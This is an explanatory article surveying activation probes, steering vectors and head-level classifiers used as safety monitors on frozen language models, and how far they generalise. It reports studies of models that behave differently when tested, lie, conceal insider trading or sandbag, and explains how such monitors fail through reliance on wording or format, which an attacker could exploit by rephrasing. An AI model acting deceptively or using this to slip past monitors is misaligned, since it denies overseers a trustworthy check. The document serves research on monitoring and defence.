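# Training-free safety retrofits and how far they can be trusted on unseen models

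## What a training-free safety retrofit is and what it takes for granted

A training-free safety retrofit is a safety measure that engineers add to a finished language model without further training. It uses the numbers the model computes internally while processing a prompt. Some retrofits only flag harmful requests, such as a request for nerve agent instructions, before the model answers them. Others change those numbers partway through processing so that the model refuses a harmful request or stops refusing a harmless one.

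Retraining is expensive, and licensing terms can forbid it. *AISA* (Song, Xie and Yin, 2026) mentions platforms that must prevent harmful output but aren't allowed to change the model's parameters. Operators can also install and remove a retrofit quickly, which helps when someone publishes a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get a model past its safety training). But engineers build a retrofit from one model's activity on one set of examples, and users usually want to apply it to other prompts, and often to another model.

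### Inside the model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Two openly available models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, have 32 and 48 layers respectively. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can include information about the noun it stands for. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own pattern of drawing on earlier tokens. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately.

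Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so what travels up through the model is a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is a token's vector after layer $\ell$, then, in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

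$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into a probability for every possible next token. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A single head works in a much smaller space, often with 64 or 128 dimensions.

An activation is any such vector, at a given layer and a given token. The model computes new activations for each prompt using its weights, which are the parameters set during training and stay the same across prompts. A frozen model is one whose weights are left unchanged. A retrofit keeps the model frozen and works only with activations, so the operator can restore the original model by switching the retrofit off.

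### Collect, derive, use

Nearly all these methods follow the same three stages. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists them as collecting activations from a labelled dataset, deriving directions from them, and injecting the directions back into the model while it generates text. A detector differs only in the last stage, where it scores the activation without changing it.

To catch harmful requests, for example, the builder gathers harmful and harmless prompts, runs each through the frozen model, and saves the activation at a chosen layer and token. The last token is a common choice because the attention heads can draw on the whole prompt by then. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) prefer contrastive pairs, meaning two versions of one example that differ in the property of interest, in their survey of more than 130 papers, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation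 Engineering for Large Language Models*. Any other difference between the harmful and harmless sets can also end up in the signal.

The simplest way to derive a signal is to average the activations in each class and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} h_i^{+} \; - \; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} h_j^{-}$$

where the $h^{+}$ are the activations on the $n_+$ harmful prompts and the $h^{-}$ those on the $n_-$ harmless ones. This is the difference of class means.

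Suppose, in two dimensions, that two harmful prompts give the activations (4, 3) and (6, 5), and two harmless ones give (1, 2) and (3, 4). The harmful mean is (5, 4), the harmless mean is (2, 3), and the difference is $v$ = (3, 1). Reading with $v$ means multiplying each activation by $v$ coordinate by coordinate and adding the products. The harmful prompts score 15 and 23 and the harmless ones 5 and 13, so any cut-off between 13 and 15 separates them. Writing with $v$, which is called steering, means adding it to an activation. The harmless (1, 2) becomes (4, 3), the same activation as one of the harmful prompts. In practice, a strength setting $\alpha$ scales the vector, so an activation $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$.

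The other common way to derive a signal is to fit a small classifier, called a probe, that predicts the label from the activation. A linear probe also gives a direction and a score, but fitting it means finding the direction that best separates the classes, which need not be the line between their centres. In the example, both classes spread out along the diagonal. That spread doesn't affect scores along the direction (1, −1), which separates the classes more cleanly, with both harmful prompts scoring 1 and both harmless ones −1.

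The same gap appears in real models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a continuous range of directions between this kind of discriminant and the plain difference of means. For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models they studied, the direction that steered the concept best was closer to the difference of means than the direction that read it best.

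*SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2025) goes through all three stages to stop a model from refusing harmless questions, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room. It takes 64 harmful questions from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 64 harmless ones from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. It records last-token activations for both sets and subtracts the harmless mean from the harmful mean to get a vector that points towards refusal. For each new question, it measures how closely the activations resemble a stored pattern for harmful questions. If the similarity reaches a threshold, it adds the vector to the middle layers only; otherwise, it subtracts the vector from those layers. Across four models, false refusals fell by an average of 24.7 percentage points on one benchmark of harmless but alarming-sounding questions and by 26.3 on another.

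It is a neat result from 128 questions. It also shows how much the method depends on the choice of examples, because AdvBench and TruthfulQA differ in subject matter and phrasing as well as harm, and the subtraction keeps all of these differences.

### What "training-free" leaves out

Many methods described as training-free are not entirely free of training. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term strictly, allowing no gradient-based optimisation (the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn) in the model or in any component added to it. The difference of means meets this definition because it only involves averaging.

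AISA would not meet the strict definition. It leaves the model's weights alone, but it fits a linear classifier to every attention head using roughly 8,000 labelled prompts, ranks the heads by their accuracy on further labelled prompts, keeps the best 16, and tunes two thresholds. Even Wang and colleagues, who call their method training-free, fit a classifier to each head to choose which heads to steer. So "training-free" can also mean only that nobody trains the language model itself. This looser meaning is better for deciding how far to trust a retrofit, because a direction computed by averaging depends on its model and examples just as a direction from a fitted classifier does.

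Labelled data is the main hidden requirement, and the amount needed varies widely. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. To get halfway from guessing to the best performance the model size allows, the probe needed 8,200 labels on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 240 on the 72-billion-parameter one. Somebody also has to choose the layer, the token, the number of heads and the steering strength, usually by trying several settings and keeping what works on held-out examples from the same source.

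The published evidence is also thinner than the number of methods suggests. Si and colleagues surveyed 27 papers, including some on methods that work through prompts or the choice of output words. Of these, 22 aimed to reduce unsafe outputs or jailbreaks, but few looked at side effects such as refusing too much, and about half tested no model with 12 billion or more parameters.

Two other kinds of safeguard do a similar job. In safety fine-tuning, the developer changes the model's weights by training it further on examples of good answers or by rewarding the answers people prefer, so the model behaves differently without anything attached to it. A guard model is a separate classifier, often a language model itself, that labels text as safe or unsafe and leaves the main model unchanged. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are well-known examples. *NExT-Guard* (2026) classes both as post-hoc safeguards,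 which classify a prompt or response only once it is complete.

A guard model requires an extra model call, while a probe reuses computation that the main model already performs. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) argues for probes on these efficiency grounds. But Duan (2026) points out in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that a text-based guard is easier to reuse across models, because it needs only text, while a probe depends on the internal geometry of one version of one model. Operators can use both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a production-grade system built at Anthropic in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier model.

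### How to measure a detector

A detector gives each prompt a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which the system flags a prompt. Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the system flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe prompts that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both.

The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If we add a third harmless prompt to the example, with the activation (5, 2), it scores 17 along the difference of means. The harmful prompt then scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, so the AUC is 0.83. With the threshold at 14, recall is 100% and the false-positive rate is one in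 three.

A detector with a high AUC can still work badly in practice, for two reasons. First, harmful prompts are rare in most real traffic. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will correctly flag 800 prompts per million and wrongly flag 9,990. Second, the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding ten to every score in the example leaves the AUC at 0.83, but a threshold of 14 then flags everything. This matters whenever someone moves a detector to new data or a new model and keeps the old threshold.

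### Three meanings of "unseen"

Papers often report that a signal works on "unseen" cases. The word can refer to new inputs, to a changed version of the same model, or to an unrelated model, and success with one is weak evidence of success with the others.

With new inputs, the model's weights are the same as when the builder fitted the signal, and only the prompts differ. The new prompts may be longer, come from another dataset, or use a jailbreak that did not exist when the builder collected the examples. Researchers call this a distribution shift.

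A changed version, or successor, is a model that somebody derived from the original. There are several ways to make one:

- Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new data.
- LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices (an adapter) and leaves the original weights alone.
- Quantisation stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory.
- Distillation trains a student model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a larger one.

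Unless the successor was made by distillation, it normally has the same layers and dimensions as the original, so the old probe will run on it without an error even if it no longer works. Duan found that such probes mostly still worked after quantisation but often performed worse after fine-tuning.

An unrelated model comes from a separate training run, often by a different company, so the old direction may have the wrong number of coordinates for it. Sadeghi and Becker say that a direction from one model cannot be used directly in another, because the two models' activations lie in spaces with different dimensions and axes.

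The problem would remain even if the models had the same number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues observe that the axes of the residual stream have no fixed meaning, and that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. In the example with four prompts, a quarter turn moves each activation (x, y) to (−y, x). The harmful prompts move to (−3, 4) and (−5, 6), and the harmless ones to (−2, 1) and (−4, 3). Along the old direction (3, 1), both pairs now score −5 and −9. The AUC drops from 1 to 0.5, although the model gives the same answers as before and has lost no information. Rotating the direction as well, to (−1, 3), recovers the old scores exactly.

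### Reusing the signal or repeating the recipe

Someone who wants a retrofit on a second model can either reuse the fitted signal, by applying the old probe or vector unchanged, or repeat the recipe, by running the extraction procedure on the new model to get new activations and a new fit. Repeating the recipe usually requires new labels too. Labels that describe the prompt ("this request is harmful") can be reused, but labels that describe what the model did ("it refused", "it lied") have to be collected again.

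When papers report success across models, they often mean only that the same procedure worked when repeated on each one. Song and colleagues tested AISA on 12 models, fitting the classifiers separately on each model's activations, and describe its signal as robust regardless of a model's family, size or alignment. Their results are good evidence that the same procedure can find a usable signal in many models, but no evidence that a probe fitted on Mistral would work on Llama. Wu and Wei treat it as normal that each new model needs its own probe, new labels and a new choice of probe design.

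Actual reuse is rarer and takes extra work. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes a learned map between the residual streams of two models, and uses it to apply a probe trained on the small model Pythia-70m to activations from the larger Pythia-160m without retraining the probe. Fitting the map still requires running the new model on some text.

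### The case for reliance

Anyone who installs a retrofit and then relies on it accepts an argument, usually without spelling it out. In full it has five premises.

1. **The signal tracks the safety property and not its wording.** If the harmful examples mention explosives and the harmless ones mention recipes, a probe can score perfectly on vocabulary alone. The worry is a practical one: Wu and Wei built their own datasets partly because on many public ones the words by themselves give the label away.

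2. **The signal holds on new inputs.** Both the ranking of prompts and the threshold have to carry over, and the threshold can fail while the ranking survives.

3. **The signal survives changes to the weights.** Companies compress and fine-tune the models they run, and often leave the monitor as it was.

4. **Someone can carry the signal to another model or rebuild it there.** Either route would do, but they differ in cost, and rebuilding needs labelled data on which to check the result.

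5. **For steering, writing the signal changes behaviour as intended and does no harm elsewhere.** There is some reason for optimism, since in many chat models a single direction mediates refusal. Side effects are the difficulty. When Cao and colleagues reduced false refusals on Llama2-7b-chat, its refusal rate on the genuinely unsafe questions in the same benchmark slipped from 100% to 93.5%.

Few users need all five. A company that monitors one frozen model with a probe needs only the first two, at least until it updates the model. A vendor that sells a ready-made probe for its customers' models needs the first four.

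The premise about wording deserves particular suspicion, because when it fails, the other premises can still appear to hold. Harmful vocabulary is much the same whichever model processes it, so a recipe that picks up vocabulary will work on a dozen models in a row and seem more convincing with each one.

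## Probes: does the classifier read harm or only the wording?

The first premise, that the signal tracks harm and not its wording, can fail even if the model and its traffic stay the same, because the probe may have learned the wording from the start. The arithmetic of a probe makes this error easy.

### From activation to score

Most safety probes are logistic regressions. For an activation $x$ with $d$ coordinates, the probe computes a score and converts it into a probability:

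$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b, \qquad p(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(x)}}$$

Here $w$ is a vector of $d$ weights and $b$ is a constant. A score of zero corresponds to a probability of one half, which is the default threshold. Engineers usually standardise the activations first, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate dominates just because its values are large. Fitting the probe means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

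$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i s(x_i)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is +1 for an unsafe training prompt and −1 for a safe one. The sum penalises scores on the wrong side of zero, and the $\lambda$ term keeps the weights small.

In the earlier four-prompt example, the direction (1, −1) gave scores of 1 and −1. With $b$ = 0, these become probabilities of 0.73 for the harmful prompts and 0.27 for the harmless ones. Tripling the weights changes the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05 without moving the boundary. Once the classes are fully separated, a longer $w$ always improves the fit, so the weights would grow without limit if there were no $\lambda$ term.

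Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and a training set may have a few hundred prompts, so many different directions separate the training prompts perfectly. Nothing in the formula favours the direction that corresponds to harm. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) points out that movement perpendicular to the probe's direction $w$ leaves the score unchanged.

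### Which tokens, which layer

The formula needs one vector, but a prompt has one activation per token at every layer. Somebody has to decide how to pool them. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compare the usual options on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Last-token pooling uses only the final token's activation. Mean pooling averages over all the chosen tokens. Attention pooling learns a weight for each token from a fitted vector $q$:

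$$a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_u e^{q \cdot h_u}}, \qquad x = \sum_t a_t h_t$$

Suppose one token in a ten-token prompt scores +5 and the other nine score −1. The mean is −0.4, so the probe passes the prompt. If attention pooling puts half the weight on the high-scoring token, the score is 2 and the probe flags the prompt. Attention pooling therefore helps when the harm is in one phrase, but it also makes it easy for the probe to rely on a trigger word.

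The choice of which tokens to pool matters just as much. In Bajwa and Poesio's data on high-stakes conversations, 53% of the tokens in a training row were template markers, which were identical in both classes and diluted the signal until the researchers removed them. For deception, they exclude the system prompt (the instructions placed before the conversation) because it explicitly describes the assistant as "honest" or "deceptive". If it were included, a probe would get an excellent score just by detecting that label.

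No single token position works best for probes on every dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B against datasets left out of training. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the probe caught 65% of prompts when it read the last template token before the model's reply and 43% when it read the last token of the user's message. On a set of emails with hidden instructions for the model, it caught 29% at the template token and 71% at the user's last token.

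The choice of layer can matter even more. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) used the same recipe to train deception probes at two layers of Llama-3.3-70B, then tested them on replies in which the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The AUC was 0.936 at layer 40 but only 0.109 at layer 20, where the probe rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies almost nine times in ten.

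Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, reached a different conclusion after testing 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Layer explained 2.7% of the variation in performance and the choice of tokens 0.6%, while the wording of the instructions used to make the training examples explained 70.6%. They compared only three layers, so the layer result is weak evidence of how much a bad choice outside that range would matter. The effect of wording is more worrying, because two careful teams could build quite different detectors by phrasing "be deceptive" differently.

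### Why a held-out score proves little

The usual test of a probe is to shuffle the labelled prompts, hold out a fifth, and measure accuracy on the held-out prompts. This detects a probe that has memorised individual prompts, but not one that has learned a pattern that holds throughout the collection but not elsewhere.

Fomin's benchmark combines 18 datasets, with about 105,000 prompts in total, and most of the datasets are either entirely malicious or entirely benign. All the Enron emails are benign, for example, so a probe can get them right by recognising office email. A classifier fitted to the activations identified the source dataset correctly 89.1% of the time. With ordinary cross-validation (repeated random splits), the harm probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop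 was between 8 and 16.5 points.

A text-only baseline tests for such shortcuts more directly. The builder fits a second classifier to the same labels but gives it only the words. In Tsatsos's version, each prompt becomes a list of word counts, with common words weighted down, and a logistic regression takes that list in place of the activation. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns the comparison into a rule. A probe counts as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the text classifier and the trivial strategy of always guessing the commonest label:

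$$\text{gain} = \text{acc}_{\text{probe}} - \max(\text{acc}_{\text{text}}, \text{acc}_{\text{majority}})$$

By this rule, a probe that gets 80% accuracy where a text classifier gets 60% is better evidence than a probe that gets 97% where a text classifier gets 96%. This assumes that always guessing the most common label is no more accurate than the text classifier.

Beating a word-count baseline shows only that the probe uses more than simple cues. The model computes its activations from the text, so a powerful enough text classifier could in principle recover anything about the prompt that a probe can. The comparison is more informative for properties of the model itself, such as whether it can answer a question correctly, because the text alone may not determine them.

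Control labels measure how well a probe can do when there is no real structure to find. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed an older language model, ELMo, for parts of speech. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the network could achieve much more by memorisation alone. ELMo's first layer also gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity.

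Opinions differ on how useful selectivity is. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control tasks used to measure it are rather trivial, because a lookup table with no learned parameters solves them for every word in the training set. Low selectivity also doesn't prove that a probe used a shortcut. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a sign that nobody can tell whether the probe did.

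Randomly shuffling the labels "harmful" and "harmless" among prompts is a poor control for a safety probe. The word "bomb" no longer predicts the label, so a keyword detector fails the control and looks selective, even though it reads only the wording. A useful control has to keep the suspected shortcut working. Hewitt and Liang's control does this for word identity, because each word keeps its tag. For a harm probe, the equivalent is to check how well a direction that carries no information about harm scores on the same test.

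Al Zami and colleagues ran a check of this kind with 1,000 random directions. On the replies about hazardous questions, about one direction in forty had an AUC of 0.926 or more without any fitting. Nearly all the lies in that dataset are denials of knowledge and most of the honest answers are not, so checking only whether a reply contains a denial gives an AUC of 0.916. These figures make the layer-40 probe's AUC of 0.936 much less impressive.

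### The case that probes read wording

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case against using probes to detect malicious requests. They trained classifiers on the last token's final-layer activation in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. When training and test prompts came from the same pair of datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate. Naive Bayes classifiers, which learn only how often each word or short phrase occurs in each class, scored between 84% and 100% on the same splits, mostly above 95%.

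Probes trained on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and one of two malicious datasets detected between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench, neither of which was in their training data. Using a larger model did not help. With the better of the two malicious training sets, the probe on Llama-3.1-70B detected 13% of HarmBench, while the probe on the 8-billion-parameter version detected 29%.

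Wang and colleagues found that probes collapse on new data, but they scored word-count classifiers only on same-dataset splits. Tsatsos's summary, that both methods fail on new data, therefore goes further than their paper. Tsatsos did run a text classifier on new prompts, and its AUC fell from 0.728 to 0.640.

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only malicious prompts, so accuracy on these new datasets is recall at one fixed threshold and doesn't measure how well the probes rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. Wang and colleagues also trained their probes on narrow data, and their two probes on Llama-3.1-8B caught 15.2% and 41.7% of AdvBench. Fomin's probe on the same model, trained on many more datasets but not on AdvBench, caught 90.8% of it but only 42.8% of HarmBench. More varied training data seems to solve part of the problem.

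Rewritten prompts provide more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt while keeping its grammar, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. Probes trained on the originals classified only 8% to 37% of these "cleaned" prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o then changed the sentence patterns of the cleaned prompts but kept their meaning, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Both versions were harmless, but the probes' classifications changed with the phrasing.

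One weakness in the set-up is that the instructions to GPT-4o called for replacements that sound or look like the original, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some cleaned prompts may therefore look like misspelt harmful requests, which a sensible detector might well flag. But this can't explain the result of a separate test. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe half of the XSTest benchmark, which consists of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

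Changing the layer or the classifier did not fix the probes either. With one training set, even the probe on the first layer scored 94% to 98% on held-out prompts from the same data, which suggests that this test requires little understanding. Its recall on AdvBench was 23% to 33%, compared with 32% to 46% for the middle layer.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the answers were right at least 96.5% of the time. They infer that the models do represent harm and that the probes fail to use that information. This goes slightly beyond what they tested, because they asked only about the original prompts, which word counts also classify well, and not about the cleaned ones. The results therefore don't show whether the models could correctly classify the cleaned prompts, on which the probes failed.

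### When format stands in for context

The same confusion affects probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Safety researchers care about this ability because a model that behaves well only during tests would make the results misleading. The standard probe compares benchmark questions with ordinary chat messages, and these differ in layout as well as in purpose.

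In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used four sets of prompts to separate whether a prompt is a test from how it is formatted. For tests, Devbunova used questions from standard benchmarks in benchmark format, while opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark, stood in for tests in casual format. For real use in casual format, Devbunova took first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A language model rewrote ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems to provide real use in benchmark format. The benchmark questions and the casual ShareGPT messages had matching lengths, with 1,076 prompts in each set.

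The table gives the share of each set that the probe labelled "evaluation", at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Training data | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Real use, casual format | Real use, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests against casual real use | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe relied on format, labelling nearly all the reformatted user requests as tests and missing every casual test. Rewriting user messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than the style. Training on all four sets removed the correlation between format and label, and false positives fell from 94.5% to 7.2%.

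The repair is impressive but less secure than the table suggests. Devbunova tested the repaired probe on a random fifth of the same pool, the kind of split that inflated the scores of the malicious-request probes. Every real-use prompt came from ShareGPT and no test prompt did, so the probe could have learned to recognise ShareGPT material regardless of its layout. Both probes also labelled all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as real use. Those prompts exist for testing, but most of them look like requests a user might type.

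Language models make the same mistake when asked outright. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to tell tests from real use on Devbunova's prompts. The best had an AUC of 0.622, and several that had done well on chat transcripts fell to about chance. The paper's own probes, however, kept an AUC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' answers below chance. The activations evidently still differed between the classes, though a high AUC doesn't show how.

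Building a probe from matched pairs of prompts removes unrelated differences, but the probe still depends heavily on the words that distinguish the two prompts in each pair. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs with the same task, style and length, which differ only in the words that signal a test or real use. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) varied these words, writing six ways of announcing a test and six of implying real use, and wrapped all 36 combinations around identical tasks. Two directions built from the same phrases and different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Directions built from different phrases had a cosine similarity of only 0.37.

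Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and Noël could produce either answer by changing one phrase. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, with the wording that announced a test held fixed, the correlation between model size and probe score ranged from +0.94 to −0.82 depending on the phrase used to indicate real use. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the score. Noël also scored directions that carried no information about evaluation. These reproduced a substantial part of each published result, because surface form alone largely separates the prompts in the usual test set.

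### Deception, where the words can be identical

Deception looks like the best opportunity for probes, because the same sentence can be honest in one conversation and a lie in another. The best-known attempt is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). As Bajwa and Poesio describe the design, each training pair uses the same true statement as the assistant's reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The reply stops five tokens early, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. The probe reads only the reply, which has the same words in both classes, so a word-count classifier limited to those words would do no better than chance.

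Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe, which was trained on simple facts, generalised to transcripts in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a test, with an AUC above 0.96. But it sometimes fired on completely honest replies, and a follow-up by Parrack and colleagues found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. This makes sense given the training pairs, because an instruction to act as a deceptive person is also an instruction to act, and the labels don't separate the two.

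The recipe performed worse in later tests on wider collections of datasets. When Natarajan and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 9B and ten deception datasets, the average AUC was 0.689. On one dataset, where models are pressured to contradict facts they have learned, it was 0.374, worse than guessing. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the classes in those nine were separable. New instruction pairs aimed at particular kinds of deception raised the average to 0.797, but only when the researchers picked the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results. The best single pair chosen in advance gave 0.721.

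The source of the training text may be part of the problem. In the original recipe, the researchers insert the reply instead of having the model write it, which makes the text "off-policy". Kirch and colleagues, whose 2026 study Al Zami and colleagues cite, found that probes perform worse when trained on such text, and that probes for intentional behaviour such as deception generalise worse than probes for properties visible in the text. The difference is plausible, because a bulleted list is visible whoever wrote it, but a false sentence inserted by a researcher may lack the internal activity that accompanies a lie the model produces itself.

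Al Zami and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained one probe on instruction pairs and another on 3,285 of Llama's own lies and honest answers. The probe trained on Llama's answers had an AUC 0.10 higher, averaged over five deception datasets. But the two training sets also differ in their scenarios, so authorship may not explain the whole gain.

Al Zami and colleagues also ran the cleanest test of wording in this literature. They kept only the replies to hazardous questions that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama-3.3-70B, this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The supervised probe at layer 40 had an AUC of 0.779, while 97.5% of random directions scored below 0.733. The probe therefore seems to pick up a modest signal beyond the reply's wording. That signal may reflect the question's topic rather than the model's knowledge, because the lies and the honest denials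 answer different questions. On the full dataset, the same probe caught none of the 139 lies when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

### What defenders of probes can claim

Defenders of probes can blame these failures on the training data and argue that harder data gives fairer results. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest itself, where the safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. On kinds of prompt left out of training, the probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC. On OR-Bench, another benchmark of harmless requests that sound alarming, they led by 0.03 to 0.20 but still flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests. These results are decent evidence that a probe can use more than word counts, but they come from 450 training prompts and four base models, and for one model the lead on OR-Bench was too small to distinguish from noise.

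Another approach changes what the model computes before the probe reads it. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, follow the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input, and read the activation at the end of that instruction. This raised the AUC on datasets left out of training by up to about four points on average, and it helped with last-token, mean and attention pooling. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so the gain doesn't come from attack vocabulary in the instruction. They claim that the ranking carries over better to new data, but explicitly don't claim that the probe reads harmfulness.

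Subtracting the shortcut afterwards has worked less well. Fomin removed the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the source dataset, and accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions barely changed it. The information that identifies a dataset apparently overlaps with the information that identifies an attack, so it is better to choose examples that separate the two from the start.

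A more pragmatic defence of probes is that a detector can be useful without understanding what it reads. Fomin compared a probe with Llama Guard, a text-based guard model, at similar false-positive rates (3.7% for the probe and 3.0% for Llama Guard). On datasets left out of the probe's training, the probe caught 59.5% of jailbreaks and 53.1% of instructions hidden in outside material, while Llama Guard caught 28.9% and 27.4%. Llama Guard caught far more of the plain harmful requests, 97.4% against the probe's 64.7%. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) put probes inside guard models to predict when the guard models' verdicts were wrong. Across three guard models and two datasets, the probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the guard model had passed. The change in the share of safe items blocked ranged from a fall of 5.3 percentage points to a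 rise of 7.

These practical gains are worth having even though the probe partly follows wording, since harmful requests often use characteristic words. But a word filter takes less compute and, like any text-based guard, is easier to reuse, so the probe is worth the extra effort only to the extent that it outperforms such a filter. Relying on wording also causes predictable failures. An attacker can rephrase a request, and Fomin's tests don't measure how well the probe handles this because they use fixed datasets. Harmless users can't be expected to avoid alarming words, so a nurse asking about a fatal dose will keep setting off the detector.

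## Attention heads as a source of safety signals

Safety probes usually read the residual stream, which combines the contributions of every attention head. Some retrofits read the heads separately, on the theory that a few carry a cleaner signal than the sum. The builder then has to find those few among the thousand or so heads in a mid-sized model, and repeat the search for each new model.

### Attention weights and head outputs

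For every token, a head multiplies the activation by three matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update token $t$, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to and including $t$:

$$a_{t,i} = \frac{e^{\,q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{\,q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in the head. The first formula, the softmax, gives attention weights that are positive and add up to one. The output $o_t$ is the average of the values, weighted by these attention weights. The layer multiplies $o_t$ by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

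In a head with four dimensions, the last token of the three-token prompt "Translate good morning" might have a query whose dot products with the three keys are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing these by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, whose exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first coordinates of the three values are 10, 0 and −10, the first coordinate of the output is 5.8.

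A detector can read either the weights or the output, and papers often treat the two as one signal. The weights show which tokens the head draws on, while the output is what it contributes to the rest of the computation. If the three values in the example were identical, the output would stay the same whatever the weights were. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, ranked the heads of Llama-2-7b-chat by their importance to safety, once through their weights and once through their outputs. The two top-ten lists barely overlapped. (An attention-pooled probe uses neither, because it learns its own weights over the model's activations.)

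### AISA: a classifier on every head

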